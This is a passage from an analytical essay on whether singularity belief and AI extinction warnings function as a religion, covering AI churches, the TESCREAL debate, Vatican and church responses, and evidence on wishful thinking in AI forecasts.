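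The lack of a final judgment is a more important difference. Ancient apocalypses were largely about justice. The angel tells Ezra that few will be saved, and Ezra pleads for the rest. In Revelation, God judges the dead by what they have done. In Kurzweil's account, someone might miss immortality by being poor or dying too early, but not by being wicked. Nor do people have to become morally better to enter his new world. The evangelical pastor Rick Warren, whom Cole-Turner also discusses, tells his readers that God wants them to become godly, not gods. The improvements Kurzweil describes are mostly to memory, speed and lifespan.

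A kind of judgment did once appear among people who worry about superintelligence. In 2010 a member of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, suggested that a future superintelligence might torment simulated copies of people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Some members recognised in this the vengeful God they had learned about in Sunday school. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying that the post had psychologically harmed some readers. The idea, known as Roko's basilisk, became famous anyway, but it was never part of the usual case for an intelligence explosion.

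Lindsey also thought he had evidence. He argued that the ancient prophecies about Jesus had come true in detail, so people should trust those not yet fulfilled. This is a reason to trust the source, but it doesn't explain how the predicted events would happen. Lindsey was open about that, writing that believers would rise "Without benefit of science, space suits, or interplanetary rockets". Geraci points out in *Engineering Prophecies* that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, but he acknowledges that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to technological achievements.

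Many people who expect a singularity do not expect paradise. Good, Vinge and the Singularity Institute all left the outcome open, so their versions lack the perfect world and predetermined ending of apocalyptic belief.

### Extinction warnings

Warnings of extinction by AI differ from Jewish and Christian apocalypses in more than their ending. In the Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot compares the fear of superintelligent AI with Gog and Magog, whose arrival leads to messianic redemption in Jewish thought. The comparison fits the expectation of a terrible crisis followed by abundance, but not the expectation that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to redeem. Catastrophe in the ancient texts also gives God's enemies what they deserve, whereas extinction by AI would kill the just and the unjust alike.

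The warnings also differ from apocalypses in that they are usually conditional. People who say that AI might kill everyone generally want governments or companies to do something about it. In this respect they are closer to the Hebrew prophets, who warned of disasters that people could still avert. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, but the city repented and God spared it. But engineers who warn that a dam may burst also hope to be wrong, so a conditional warning is weak evidence of religion.

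In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the anthropologist Beth Singler and the psychologist and theologian Fraser Watts suggest that AI can be viewed as a millenarian project, one devoted to bringing about a perfect age, because its ultimate goal of human-level intelligence "always seems to be in the future". That resembles the history of the Second Coming, but also the history of every long project before it succeeds, such as the eradication of smallpox, which was always in the future until the 1970s.

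The most radical reading comes from *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (Ali, 2019), by Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing. He argues that talk of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's existence, is closely tied to what he calls White Crisis, the anxiety of white people whose dominance others are challenging. In his view, "the world" that seems about to end is a world order that Europeans built by conquest from 1492 onwards, and warnings about AI may be a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for preserving it. He points out that the people who write about apocalyptic AI are overwhelmingly white, male and Western.

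The demographic point is fair and raises a reasonable question about whose dangers get attention, but it doesn't show that the warnings serve to preserve white dominance. Two computer scientists in Beijing, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and White Crisis doesn't seem a likely explanation of their views. Ali goes further and says we should judge whether apocalyptic AI is plausible through a political lens, not a scientific one. But whether people could control a machine much cleverer than themselves depends on how the machine works, which politics can't settle.

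Ali's criticism of Geraci is stronger. He objects that Geraci leaves out race, says little about Islam, and ignores Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Joachim identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who had retaken Jerusalem, as an Antichrist figure, and Columbus later drew on Joachim's ideas. Several historians regard Joachim as an important source of the modern belief in progress. If they are right, Geraci missed much of the transmission by jumping from the first century to the twentieth.

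### Why the two look alike

Kurzweil may have inherited the apocalyptic pattern from a culture where it is common, or he and the ancient apocalyptic writers may simply have wanted the same things. Scholars may also have collected the similarities and overlooked the differences.

The comparison shows some signs of selective reading. Geraci admits that nobody studying ancient Christianity could have predicted that people would want to upload their minds into robots, though he thinks one can see in hindsight how the desire arose. Because his explanation works only in hindsight, it has not been tested much. Other scholars using the same method find different sources. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman traces Kurzweil's vision to Hegel, who saw history as the process by which spirit becomes conscious of itself. Summaries can also overstate the resemblance. Tirosh-Samuelson's introduction to Cole-Turner's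 paper says that evangelicals and futurists both expect technology to transform nature, but Cole-Turner had written that technology "solves nothing for Lindsey".

Shared human concerns must explain at least part of the likeness. Gregory Jordan, a transhumanist whom Tirosh-Samuelson quotes, attributes the likeness to common "ambitions, desires, and longing". Hughes (2012), in an essay on the politics of transhumanism, thinks people began to imagine radically better lives as soon as they could think abstractly. The wish not to die certainly doesn't depend on the Bible, since China's first emperor sent expeditions to find an elixir of immortality two centuries before Christ. But he did not expect history to end within a generation or the universe to be remade.

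Geraci's comparison with Japan helps to separate these explanations. Japanese people also face death and build robots, so if the longing for immortality were enough to produce the full apocalyptic story, Japanese writers on robotics should have told it too. According to Geraci, they told a different one. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, a sacred power called *kami* can reside in trees, rocks and things people make. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots. In 1928, some people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. These robots belong to a world that is already sacred, and people don't have to leave their bodies to join them.

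This supports inheritance, but it is only a partial test, because Japan is one country and differs from the United States in more than religion. Its engineers put far more effort into humanlike robots, for example, which may have given them less reason to write about minds without bodies. Mori has said that no one can be sure a robot will ever be conscious, so his remark about buddhahood means less than it seems to. Japanese culture has also been exposed to Christian texts. In the animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a cyborg policewoman merges her mind with an AI, and the script quotes Paul's first letter to the Corinthians. It is hard to say whether that counts as a Japanese apocalypse or an imported one. Geraci himself asks for considerably more data.

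The wish to escape death probably needs no special explanation, but the singularity's timetable and its remaking of the universe look at least partly inherited from apocalyptic belief. This is a much weaker claim than the philosopher Émile Torres makes in calling the worldview "just like Christianity". Van Geuns, writing for the Social Science Research Council, doubts that scholars learn much by treating believers as dupes to be rescued. She prefers to use the idea of "secular religion" to find where people pin their hopes on a coming age. That is a better use of the comparison, which can show where a story came from but not whether machines will surpass people.

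In the table, the bare intelligence explosion means claims 1 and 2 alone.

| Feature of the ancient belief | Kurzweil's version | Bare intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation from the present world | Partly matched: death and slow brains, but no oppressors | Absent |
| A perfect world to come | Matched | Absent |
| Transformed bodies that do not die | Matched | Absent |
| Resurrection of the dead | Partly matched: simulations in place of the original bodies | Absent |
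| An outcome fixed in advance | Partly matched: a law of progress in place of God's decree | Partly matched: Good thought the explosion certain but its value uncertain |
| Arrival within about a generation | Matched | Absent |
| A known sequence of stages | Matched | Absent |
| A superhuman power takes over from people | Matched | Matched |
| A god who acts | Absent: a godlike intelligence appears only at the end | Absent |
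| Moral judgment of each person | Absent | Absent |

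## Does anyone practise it as a religion?

Geraci compared books, and a book can resemble scripture even if nobody uses it in worship. People who practise a religion usually also meet, worship, give money, mark births and deaths, and try to win converts. Hardly anyone does these things in the name of the singularity. But a few small groups call themselves religious, and some people who would reject that label have behaved in ways that others might call religious.

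### Groups that accept the label

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, registered a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015. Its mission, according to The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to better society through worship of it. Levandowski told Wired in 2017 that he could think of no word other than "god" for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though it would not make lightning or cause hurricanes.

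For two years the church existed only on paper, with no building, liturgy or website, and it reported no activities, assets, revenue or expenses to the US tax authorities. Then Google sued Uber, Levandowski's new employer, accusing him of taking 14,000 confidential files. On 16 May 2017 Uber threatened to fire him if he did not cooperate with the case. The next day he drafted the church's bylaws, which made him its leader until he resigned or died. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't settle whether he was sincere. The anthropologist Webb Keane told The Revealer that only Levandowski could say. Keane was more troubled by Levandowski's hints that machines might one day treat people as pets or livestock, depending on how those people had behaved.

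The church dissolved at the end of 2020, according to state and federal records cited in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, says it closed in February 2021, and The Revealer says near the end of that year, but the records are the better evidence. The church gave its last $175,172 to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil-rights organisation.

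In November 2023 Levandowski announced a revival and told Bloomberg that "a couple thousand people" had joined. The Revealer could find no online trace of it beyond legal filings, articles and a Reddit group with 342 members, including The Revealer's own reporter. The group posted a weekly prayer, and the one for 9 October 2024 came from the Infinite Backrooms, an archive of conversations between AI models. This is a recorded act of worship, but nobody has shown that Levandowski was involved.

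The Turing Church is easier to find, though it publicises itself less. Giulio Prisco, a physicist by training, started it around 2010. He hopes that science in the far future will find a way to copy the dead out of the past. According to the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, the church has a Discord server, a Facebook page and a newsletter, but no altar or steeple. It aims to lead humanity to the next phase of evolution and to create God through technology. No reliable count of its members exists, and many may only read the newsletter.

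Martine Rothblatt, who founded a satellite radio company and then a drug company, started Terasem with her wife Bina in the early 2000s. It teaches that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. Its characteristic practice is making a "mindfile", a store of a person's photographs, writings and answers to questionnaires. Terasem hopes future software will use this file to rebuild the person. A talking robot head called BINA48 already draws on a file about Bina. This method avoids Horgan's objection about the neural code, since nobody has to read a brain, but it loses everything the person never recorded. Anyone can store a mindfile without sharing Terasem's beliefs, so the number of believers can't be inferred from the number of files.

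The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, is the most conventionally religious of the four groups, because many of its members already belong to a church. Press reports put its membership between several hundred and about a thousand. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that spirit is a kind of matter and that people can become like God. A believer who accepts both teachings has little reason to separate resurrection by God from resurrection by engineering. Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, told Epstein that resurrection and the singularity were "the same thing" in his mind.

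Cannon also argues for God from humanity's future. If humanity survives long enough to become superhuman, and superhuman civilisations make many worlds like ours, then made worlds outnumber unmade ones, and ours was probably made too. So anyone who trusts that people will become superhuman should also trust that somebody already has, and that this somebody created us. The conclusion depends on the assumption that superhuman civilisations make many such worlds, for which nobody has any evidence. In Cannon's argument God already exists, whereas Kurzweil, as he pointed out to Epstein, would say that God doesn't exist yet.

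Terasem, the Turing Church and the Mormon transhumanists all care most about claim 4, immortality. Their beliefs don't depend on an intelligence explosion, and the resurrection Prisco envisions could happen a million years from now. Only Way of the Future based its worship on claim 1.

### Devotion without the label

Kurzweil has come close to accepting the word "religion" for his views, though he has not founded a church. *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2014) collects his remarks on God, including one that a universe saturated with intelligence would "wake up" and be as close to God as he can imagine. An Associated Press reporter later asked him whether AI was his religion, and *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025) reports that he "eventually conceded" that it was. He explained that his expectations about technology affect his attitude to being alive and to what he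 does. That makes it a religion under the functional definition, but many doctors could say the same about medicine.

A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 went further and asked members to send "singularity messages" to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. It suggested the wording "Nanobot revolution, AI aware, technological utopia: Singularity2045." It is unclear whether many members sent the messages. The organisers thought that greater awareness would make the singularity come sooner. Some Christians have likewise believed that preaching would hasten the Second Coming, but people who campaign for research money also expect greater awareness to speed up results.

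The best-known case comes from OpenAI. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They also reported that he had burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals. Employees told them he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader.

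Retellings have exaggerated the story. *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, in the German newspaper taz, describes Sutskever as seeing himself as a kind of spiritual leader and leaves out the party, so the chant sounds like part of office life. It also mentions Christian prayer groups at Google DeepMind as if they were a sign of AI worship, though their members are practising Christianity. Its better example is "The Church of AI", a self-described "cybernetic collective" that wants to build a being to support, care for and control its members. The occultist Aleister Crowley printed that group's motto, about the aim of religion and the method of science, on his journal in 1909, long before AI existed.

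A chant at a party is weak evidence of faith, because sales teams chant too, and people who work very hard on one thing tend to develop jokes and rituals about it. Balwit (2026), in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, says that "building God" is a running joke at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area and that nobody she has met means it literally. Balwit is chief of staff to Dario Amodei at Anthropic, so she knows the people involved but also has a reason to make them sound reasonable. Her account is still better evidence than Epstein's claim that Roko's basilisk is a larger and more influential belief community than Way of the Future, because Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment and has no members.

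Money is another possible reason for the language. Geraci told Fauria that there was very little money in the fantasy twenty years ago, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now has a financial incentive to say that AGI is close. Altman has called his product a "magic intelligence in the sky", which may express religious feeling or may be a way to sell the product.

### The TESCREAL thesis

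Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that the devotion is real and belongs to a larger creed. They call it TESCREAL, after seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the singularity and want to help bring about a good one. Cosmists want intelligent life to spread through the universe. Rationalists here are the people around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, who try to reason more systematically. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

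Gebru and Torres set out the thesis in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They trace the movements to early twentieth-century eugenics, which sought to improve humanity through selective breeding. They point out that the same people are involved in several of the movements, and that the movements share a vision of the future in which superintelligence brings abundance and digital minds fill space. They think this vision helps explain why companies are racing to build AGI. *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, a Nerd Reich podcast episode with Torres, uses stronger language, describing a "scary new cult religion" made of "quasi-religious faiths".

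The social history is largely right. Julian Huxley, the early transhumanist, was a prominent eugenicist. Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians' mailing list before he founded LessWrong, and Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association before he became an important influence on longtermism. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022), a friendlier writer, also treats transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism as a single strand in that field's history.

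James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the thesis lumps together people with very different politics, including left-wing transhumanists like Hughes, and that it reads like a conspiracy theory. The people it groups together also disagree about what to do. Many rationalists want governments to stop superintelligence from being developed because they expect it to kill everyone, while the extropians' successors want development to go faster. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. If these people do share a creed, it can't explain much about why companies are building superintelligence, because others who hold it oppose the technology or focus on other problems.

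Christians also disagree, sometimes violently, but it makes sense to speak of Christianity because they accept the name and share a text. Most effective altruists, by contrast, would not recognise as their own the belief that SRF puts at the centre of TESCREAL, that a superintelligence will lead humanity into paradise. Their most religious-looking practice is a public pledge, similar to a tithe, to give away at least a tenth of their income. The pledge requires no belief about AI, and much of the money goes to people who are poor and sick today. Gebru's complaint that the movements neglect present harms could be right even if TESCREAL is a bad category.

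### What surveys can show

Some of the beliefs have spread far beyond these movements. SRF reports on a study by Michael Latzer, a media researcher in Zurich, in which 45 percent of Swiss internet users said they believed in a future superintelligence. Among regular ChatGPT users, 25 percent expected that the technology would make it possible to overtake biological evolution. The two figures describe different groups, so they can't be added or compared. SRF doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions, and answers to questions like these depend heavily on wording.

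To "believe in" something can mean trusting it or merely expecting it to exist, and the German *glauben an* is similarly ambiguous. A worshipper, a frightened engineer and someone who had just read a newspaper article could all say yes. If the 45 percent were all followers of a religion, it would have a larger share of Swiss internet users than the Catholic Church has of the Swiss population. Yet a Discord server is enough for the Turing Church. Most of those people presumably just hold an opinion about technology, which is only claim 1. To find out whether it works as a religion for them, Latzer would have to ask whether it consoles them about death, whether they meet others because of it and what would change their minds.

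The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members several times in the 2000s. A clear majority of respondents described themselves as atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, and roughly a quarter identified as religious or spiritual. The association also asked whether they expected human progress to come from human accomplishment rather than from divine intervention, grace or redemption, and the great majority did. Some religious transhumanists would refuse to choose between the two. Fedorov, for example, could not have answered honestly, because he thought God had assigned people the work of raising the dead.

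These surveys reached only members who chose to reply, so their results can't be generalised to everyone who expects a singularity. They do show that most organised transhumanists did not think of themselves as religious, and that a substantial minority saw no conflict with a faith they already had. They can't show whether transhumanism served as a religion for the atheists, since a man can tick "atheist" and still plan his life around being frozen and revived. Conversely, a Buddhist who wants better medicine may keep her religion and her transhumanism separate.

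### The churches reply

Churches have mostly worried about people who will never join any of these groups. In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. It warns that substituting a human artefact for God is idolatry, and that AI may be more tempting than the old idols because it can speak, or seem to. It adds that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity. *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (Vatican, 2026), a longer text by the Vatican's theological commission, followed in March 2026. One part contrasts transhumanism with the view that life is a gift, beginning with the body a person already has.

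Pope Leo XIV then made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a letter to the whole Church, published on 25 May 2026. He had signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers' rights (Holy See Press Office, 2026, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*). The date suits the contents. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* says that most of the letter concerns the dangers of AI, and quotes the pope's demand that people free the technology from "monopolistic control". Only a few of the encyclical's 245 paragraphs deal with transhumanism. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernandez (2026), the head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, pointed to paragraphs 118 to 121 as the answer to a "mystique embedded in transhumanism" that makes overcoming every limit the highest ideal. He also said that people should be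 grateful for new medical technology.

The Vatican's objection does not depend on the forecast being false, because it would consider a superintelligence an idol even if one arrived on schedule. Cardinals are not neutral judges of whether something is a rival faith, however, and some Christians see less of a conflict. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist response to the encyclical, praises its pastoral approach and takes up its question of what the new technologies will do for "the least among us".

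Mint's *AI has a god problem*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal column, reports that the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI in August 2026 and that the National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement soon afterwards. It also describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina with a congregation of about 150. He told them that "AI wants to be God" and explained how its powers of surveillance would serve the apocalypse in Revelation. He nevertheless hopes that AI will cure diseases and doesn't want America to slow its development. Hutchinson believes in the literal Rapture and has added AI to his account of it.

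People in the AI industry have started to find the religious language awkward. After the New York Times reported that Anthropic had unsuccessfully lobbied the Vatican over whether AI could be conscious, Altman posted that he was "very uncomfortable" with people ascribing "religious force" to AI models, and called it a real safety issue. He was also criticising a competitor, and had contributed to the religious language himself with the phrase "magic intelligence in the sky".

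Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, was more relaxed about it. IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) covers his interview for the podcast God Coded, which Tablet magazine previewed on 29 November 2026. When the host asked whether people were already idolatrous towards AI, Musk replied that if they weren't yet, they probably would be. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), which circulated the remark in early December, quotes him as saying "Inevitably, somebody's going to worship AI or SI" (superintelligence). His reasons were that a superintelligence would seem godlike and that people "will worship practically anything". He did not recommend such worship, and according to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция*, he also said that the chance of superintelligence destroying all or most of humanity was not zero.

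Musk is right about how little people need to worship something. Villagers on the island of Tanna, in Vanuatu, have revered Prince Philip as a divine being. But "somebody" is a very low standard, and the Reddit group with its weekly prayer had arguably met it two years earlier. Such worship also wouldn't require belief in the singularity, since someone might pray to a chatbot without any opinion about whether machines will ever design their own successors.

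## Does a yearning for transcendence count against the forecast?

Messerly replies to Horgan that a wish can come true, and that technological immortality differs from the religious kind. He thinks religious immortality rests on yearning alone, and that we see evidence against it every day, since the dead don't talk to us. People yearn for technological immortality too, he says, but it also rests on scientific possibilities.

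The contrast is a little too simple. Many religious people do offer evidence for an afterlife, such as testimony about a resurrection, and Messerly would have to say why it fails. Showing that uploading is scientifically possible also does little to show that it will happen, since a railway tunnel under the Atlantic is possible too. But he is right that uploading has a proposed mechanism, which researchers can develop, and they may find that it doesn't work.

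Critics still use the argument from yearning. Ruby Thelot, writing for the Social Science Research Council in February 2026, asks readers to "Notice the dream being dreamed", in which technology frees the mind from a mortal body. The description is fair, but it is less clear whether noticing the dream should make anyone think it less likely to come true.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief false because of how people came to hold it. The astronomer Johannes Kepler was convinced that God was a geometer. In 1596 this led him to argue, wrongly, that God had spaced the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another. The same conviction kept him working on planetary motion for decades, and he found three laws that students still learn. Kepler had the same motive in both cases, so astronomers could not use it to judge which idea was right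 and had to compare the ideas with observations of the planets.

Horgan would commit the fallacy if he argued that people's yearning to upload a mind shows that nobody ever will. He could better argue that the yearning makes people's belief in uploading unreliable. If they would believe in it whether or not it was possible, their belief is no evidence that it is. Similarly, the weather may well be fair when a barometer is stuck at "fair", but the reading is no evidence of that, because it would be the same in a storm.

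Suppose 20 of a hundred claims are true and 80 are false, so any one of them starts with a 20 percent chance of being true. Experts who know their subject believe 80 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, so they are four times as likely to believe a true claim as a false one. They therefore believe 16 true claims and 16 false ones, and learning that they believe a claim raises its probability from 20 to 50 percent. Good's method of multiplying odds gives the same result, because odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by 4 are even odds.

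Now suppose the experts yearn for these claims to be true so strongly that they believe 80 percent of them regardless of the facts. They believe 16 true claims and 64 false ones. That makes 20 percent of the claims they believe true, the same share as among all the claims, so their opinion adds no information. Most real bias is presumably milder. If the yearning leads them to accept half of the false claims, they believe 16 true ones and 40 false ones, and their belief raises the probability that a claim is true to about 29 percent.

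The probability never falls below 20 percent in any of these cases. Someone who raised their estimate to 50 percent on the experts' word should lower it again after learning of the experts' yearning. The drop only removes what the experts' word had added and doesn't refute the claim. The probability would fall below 20 percent only if the experts were more likely to believe the claim when it was false than when it was true.

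Yearning can also affect which arguments people hear, because someone who wants a conclusion tends to look hard for evidence in its favour and stop once they have some. A reader can correct for this by seeking out the best objections, but distrusting every argument that resembles a religious one would go too far. A reply to *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that people who give up their own reasoning whenever others with similar-looking beliefs disagree would end up absurdly modest. They would have to say that Christianity is 31.1 percent likely to be the correct religion and Islam 24.9 percent.

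### Fear of death

In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection Eden co-edited, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot traced the yearning to the fear of death. She drew on terror management theory, a psychological theory that people control this fear by believing they will survive, either in an afterlife or through something that outlasts them. The hope of living on as software could control the fear for someone who can't believe in heaven.

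Proudfoot conceded that this does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of supernatural religion. She cites Sigmund Freud, who had made the same concession about religion. He called a belief an illusion if a wish motivated it, but added that illusions can come true. For example, a girl may imagine that a prince will marry her, and this occasionally happens. Freud thought it much less likely that the Messiah would come.

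Reason's *When Confronting Death Do Atheists Think of God?* describes experiments that tested part of the theory. Reminders of death made Christians more religious and firmer in denying Allah and Buddha, and made Muslims more religious and firmer in denying Jesus and Buddha. Agnostics moved towards belief in all three, but atheists did not become more religious.

The results for believers support the barometer argument, because a reminder of death strengthened their beliefs without giving them any new evidence. They don't show that the same happens with uploading. To find out, a psychologist would have to remind atheists of death and then ask how soon they expect someone to upload a mind. Other research has found that people who fear death more are more likely to approve of uploading, but people can approve of a technology without expecting it to arrive.

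Proudfoot also argued against software immortality directly. Suppose an AI creates two software copies of a dead woman. If each copy is the woman, then by the ordinary logic of identity the copies must also be the same person as each other, even though they go on to lead separate lives. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist, replied that this was nitpicking, because personal identity is too vague for such logic. He thought continuity made him the same man he had been forty years earlier. A copy created decades after someone's death would lack that continuity, but a person whose body parts were gradually replaced by electronics might keep it. Neither argument depends on anyone's feelings about death, so both apply to claim 4 whether or not anyone wants to be uploaded.

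### Do forecasters choose dates that would save them?

Zorpette suspected that believers in the singularity choose dates early enough to save themselves. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed something similar among her colleagues. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she collected public predictions of uploading and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every forecaster.

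Maes did not write up the talk or keep her data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine repeated the exercise with predictions of the singularity. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* he reported that half of the forecasters expected it before their own deaths, assuming they lived to 100. He proposed the Maes-Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

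Kelly's evidence is weak because it shows the pattern in half the cases rather than most, even with a generous lifespan of 100 years. A date within someone's lifetime also doesn't reveal a motive, since a forty-year-old who expects anything in twenty years will usually expect to see it. Good promised nobody a longer life, yet he gave a deadline for his machine that fell when he would be in his early eighties. Kelly also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve a hope of being saved. People find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place the changes they can imagine before it.

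A stricter test is whether the predicted dates cluster around the forecasters' own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the median answer in a survey, and using some judgement for wording such as "within thirty years". For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die.

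Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years centred on those deaths. In an earlier analysis, which Armstrong described in *AI timeline predictions*, the figure was 6 of 37. Sotala also counted how many predictions put AI within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 80. He found 31 of 65, or 19 of 46 when he kept only each person's earliest prediction, so most of the predicted dates fell after the forecaster would have died.

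If people choose dates that will save them, older forecasters should predict shorter waits for AI, because they have fewer years left to live. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no relation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait in a later version of the database. The correlation was -0.017, where zero means no relation and -1 means that the wait shrinks in exact step with age. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers did not record their ages, but an informal analysis found almost no link between their years in the field and the dates they gave. If anything, the more experienced researchers gave slightly later dates.

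All of this concerns human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for predictions of uploading or the singularity, which could prevent death. Maes first noticed the pattern in predictions of uploading, and her lost data were the most direct evidence on whether it holds for them. The surviving evidence shows that claim 1 is free of this bias, but it is little help in judging claim 4.

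### The twenty-year habit

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already proved wrong showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will prove them wrong during their career. If so, the bias comes from professional convenience rather than a desire for immortality.

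Their paper also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. That finding was a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed and both authors agreed. One column in their spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they had apparently read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's profession, though the data were sparse:

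| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People still repeat the mistaken finding. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites it nine years after Grace published the correction.

The researchers who work on AGI give the earliest dates. This may be because they long for it or know more about it, but they may also have chosen the work because they already thought it would succeed soon. Someone who expects AGI in a century is unlikely to make a career of it. This self-selection makes their shared optimism weaker evidence than it looks, even if they are all honest and unafraid of death.

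AI Impacts also suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner, as they should if wishful thinking shapes their forecasts. Many people who warn that AI could kill everyone also expect it soon. Wishful thinking can't easily explain that, though fear can distort a forecast too.

### Which past cases are relevant?

Some people avoid the question of motive by asking how often similar beliefs have come true. Forecasters call the set of similar cases a reference class. A LessWrong member put the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, and said that none had ever come true. The economist Robin Hanson instead puts it in a series with past technological revolutions, such as farming and industry, and argues that another is due. The singularity looks close to impossible judged by the first class and quite likely judged by the second.

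A commenter on *AI timeline predictions* called this "reference class tennis", because people choose whichever class gives the answer they already expect. The commenter thought it made as much sense to compare smarter-than-human AI with predictions about space travel, energy or neuroscience, and advised people to be less certain in both directions.

Even a perfect record of failure doesn't justify a probability of zero. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success on the next try after *n* failures and no successes is 1 in *n* + 2. After 200 failed prophecies, it would be 1 in 202, or about half a percent. Strong evidence can still raise a probability that low. The rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones, which the two sides disagree about. Prophecies of human extinction are a special case, since nobody would be left to record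 one that came true.

The earlier predictions failed for different reasons. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844. His method had no connection with anything that could cause the event, so waiting longer would not have helped. The computer scientist and later Nobel laureate Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He also got the date wrong, but he had underestimated an engineering problem, and engineers can still solve such a problem after the predicted date. Failures like Simon's are more relevant to AI forecasts than Miller's is, and they count mainly against claim 3.

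Some believers reject the religious comparison altogether. Steven Kaas titled an essay "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, compares the critics to someone who reasons that a car must be a cheetah because both are fast. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the singularity a religion just because it promises a better world. But a shared feature can still support a prediction if it causes the outcome. For example, speed makes running into a tree dangerous for both a cheetah and a car.

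For immortality, the shared feature is the longing itself. People have believed promises of immortality for thousands of years, although none of the methods worked. Several Tang emperors of China died after taking elixirs meant to make them live forever. This history is fairly good evidence that people tend to believe such promises whether or not they are true, as the barometer argument requires. The belief that machines will outdo people at mathematics has no comparable history.

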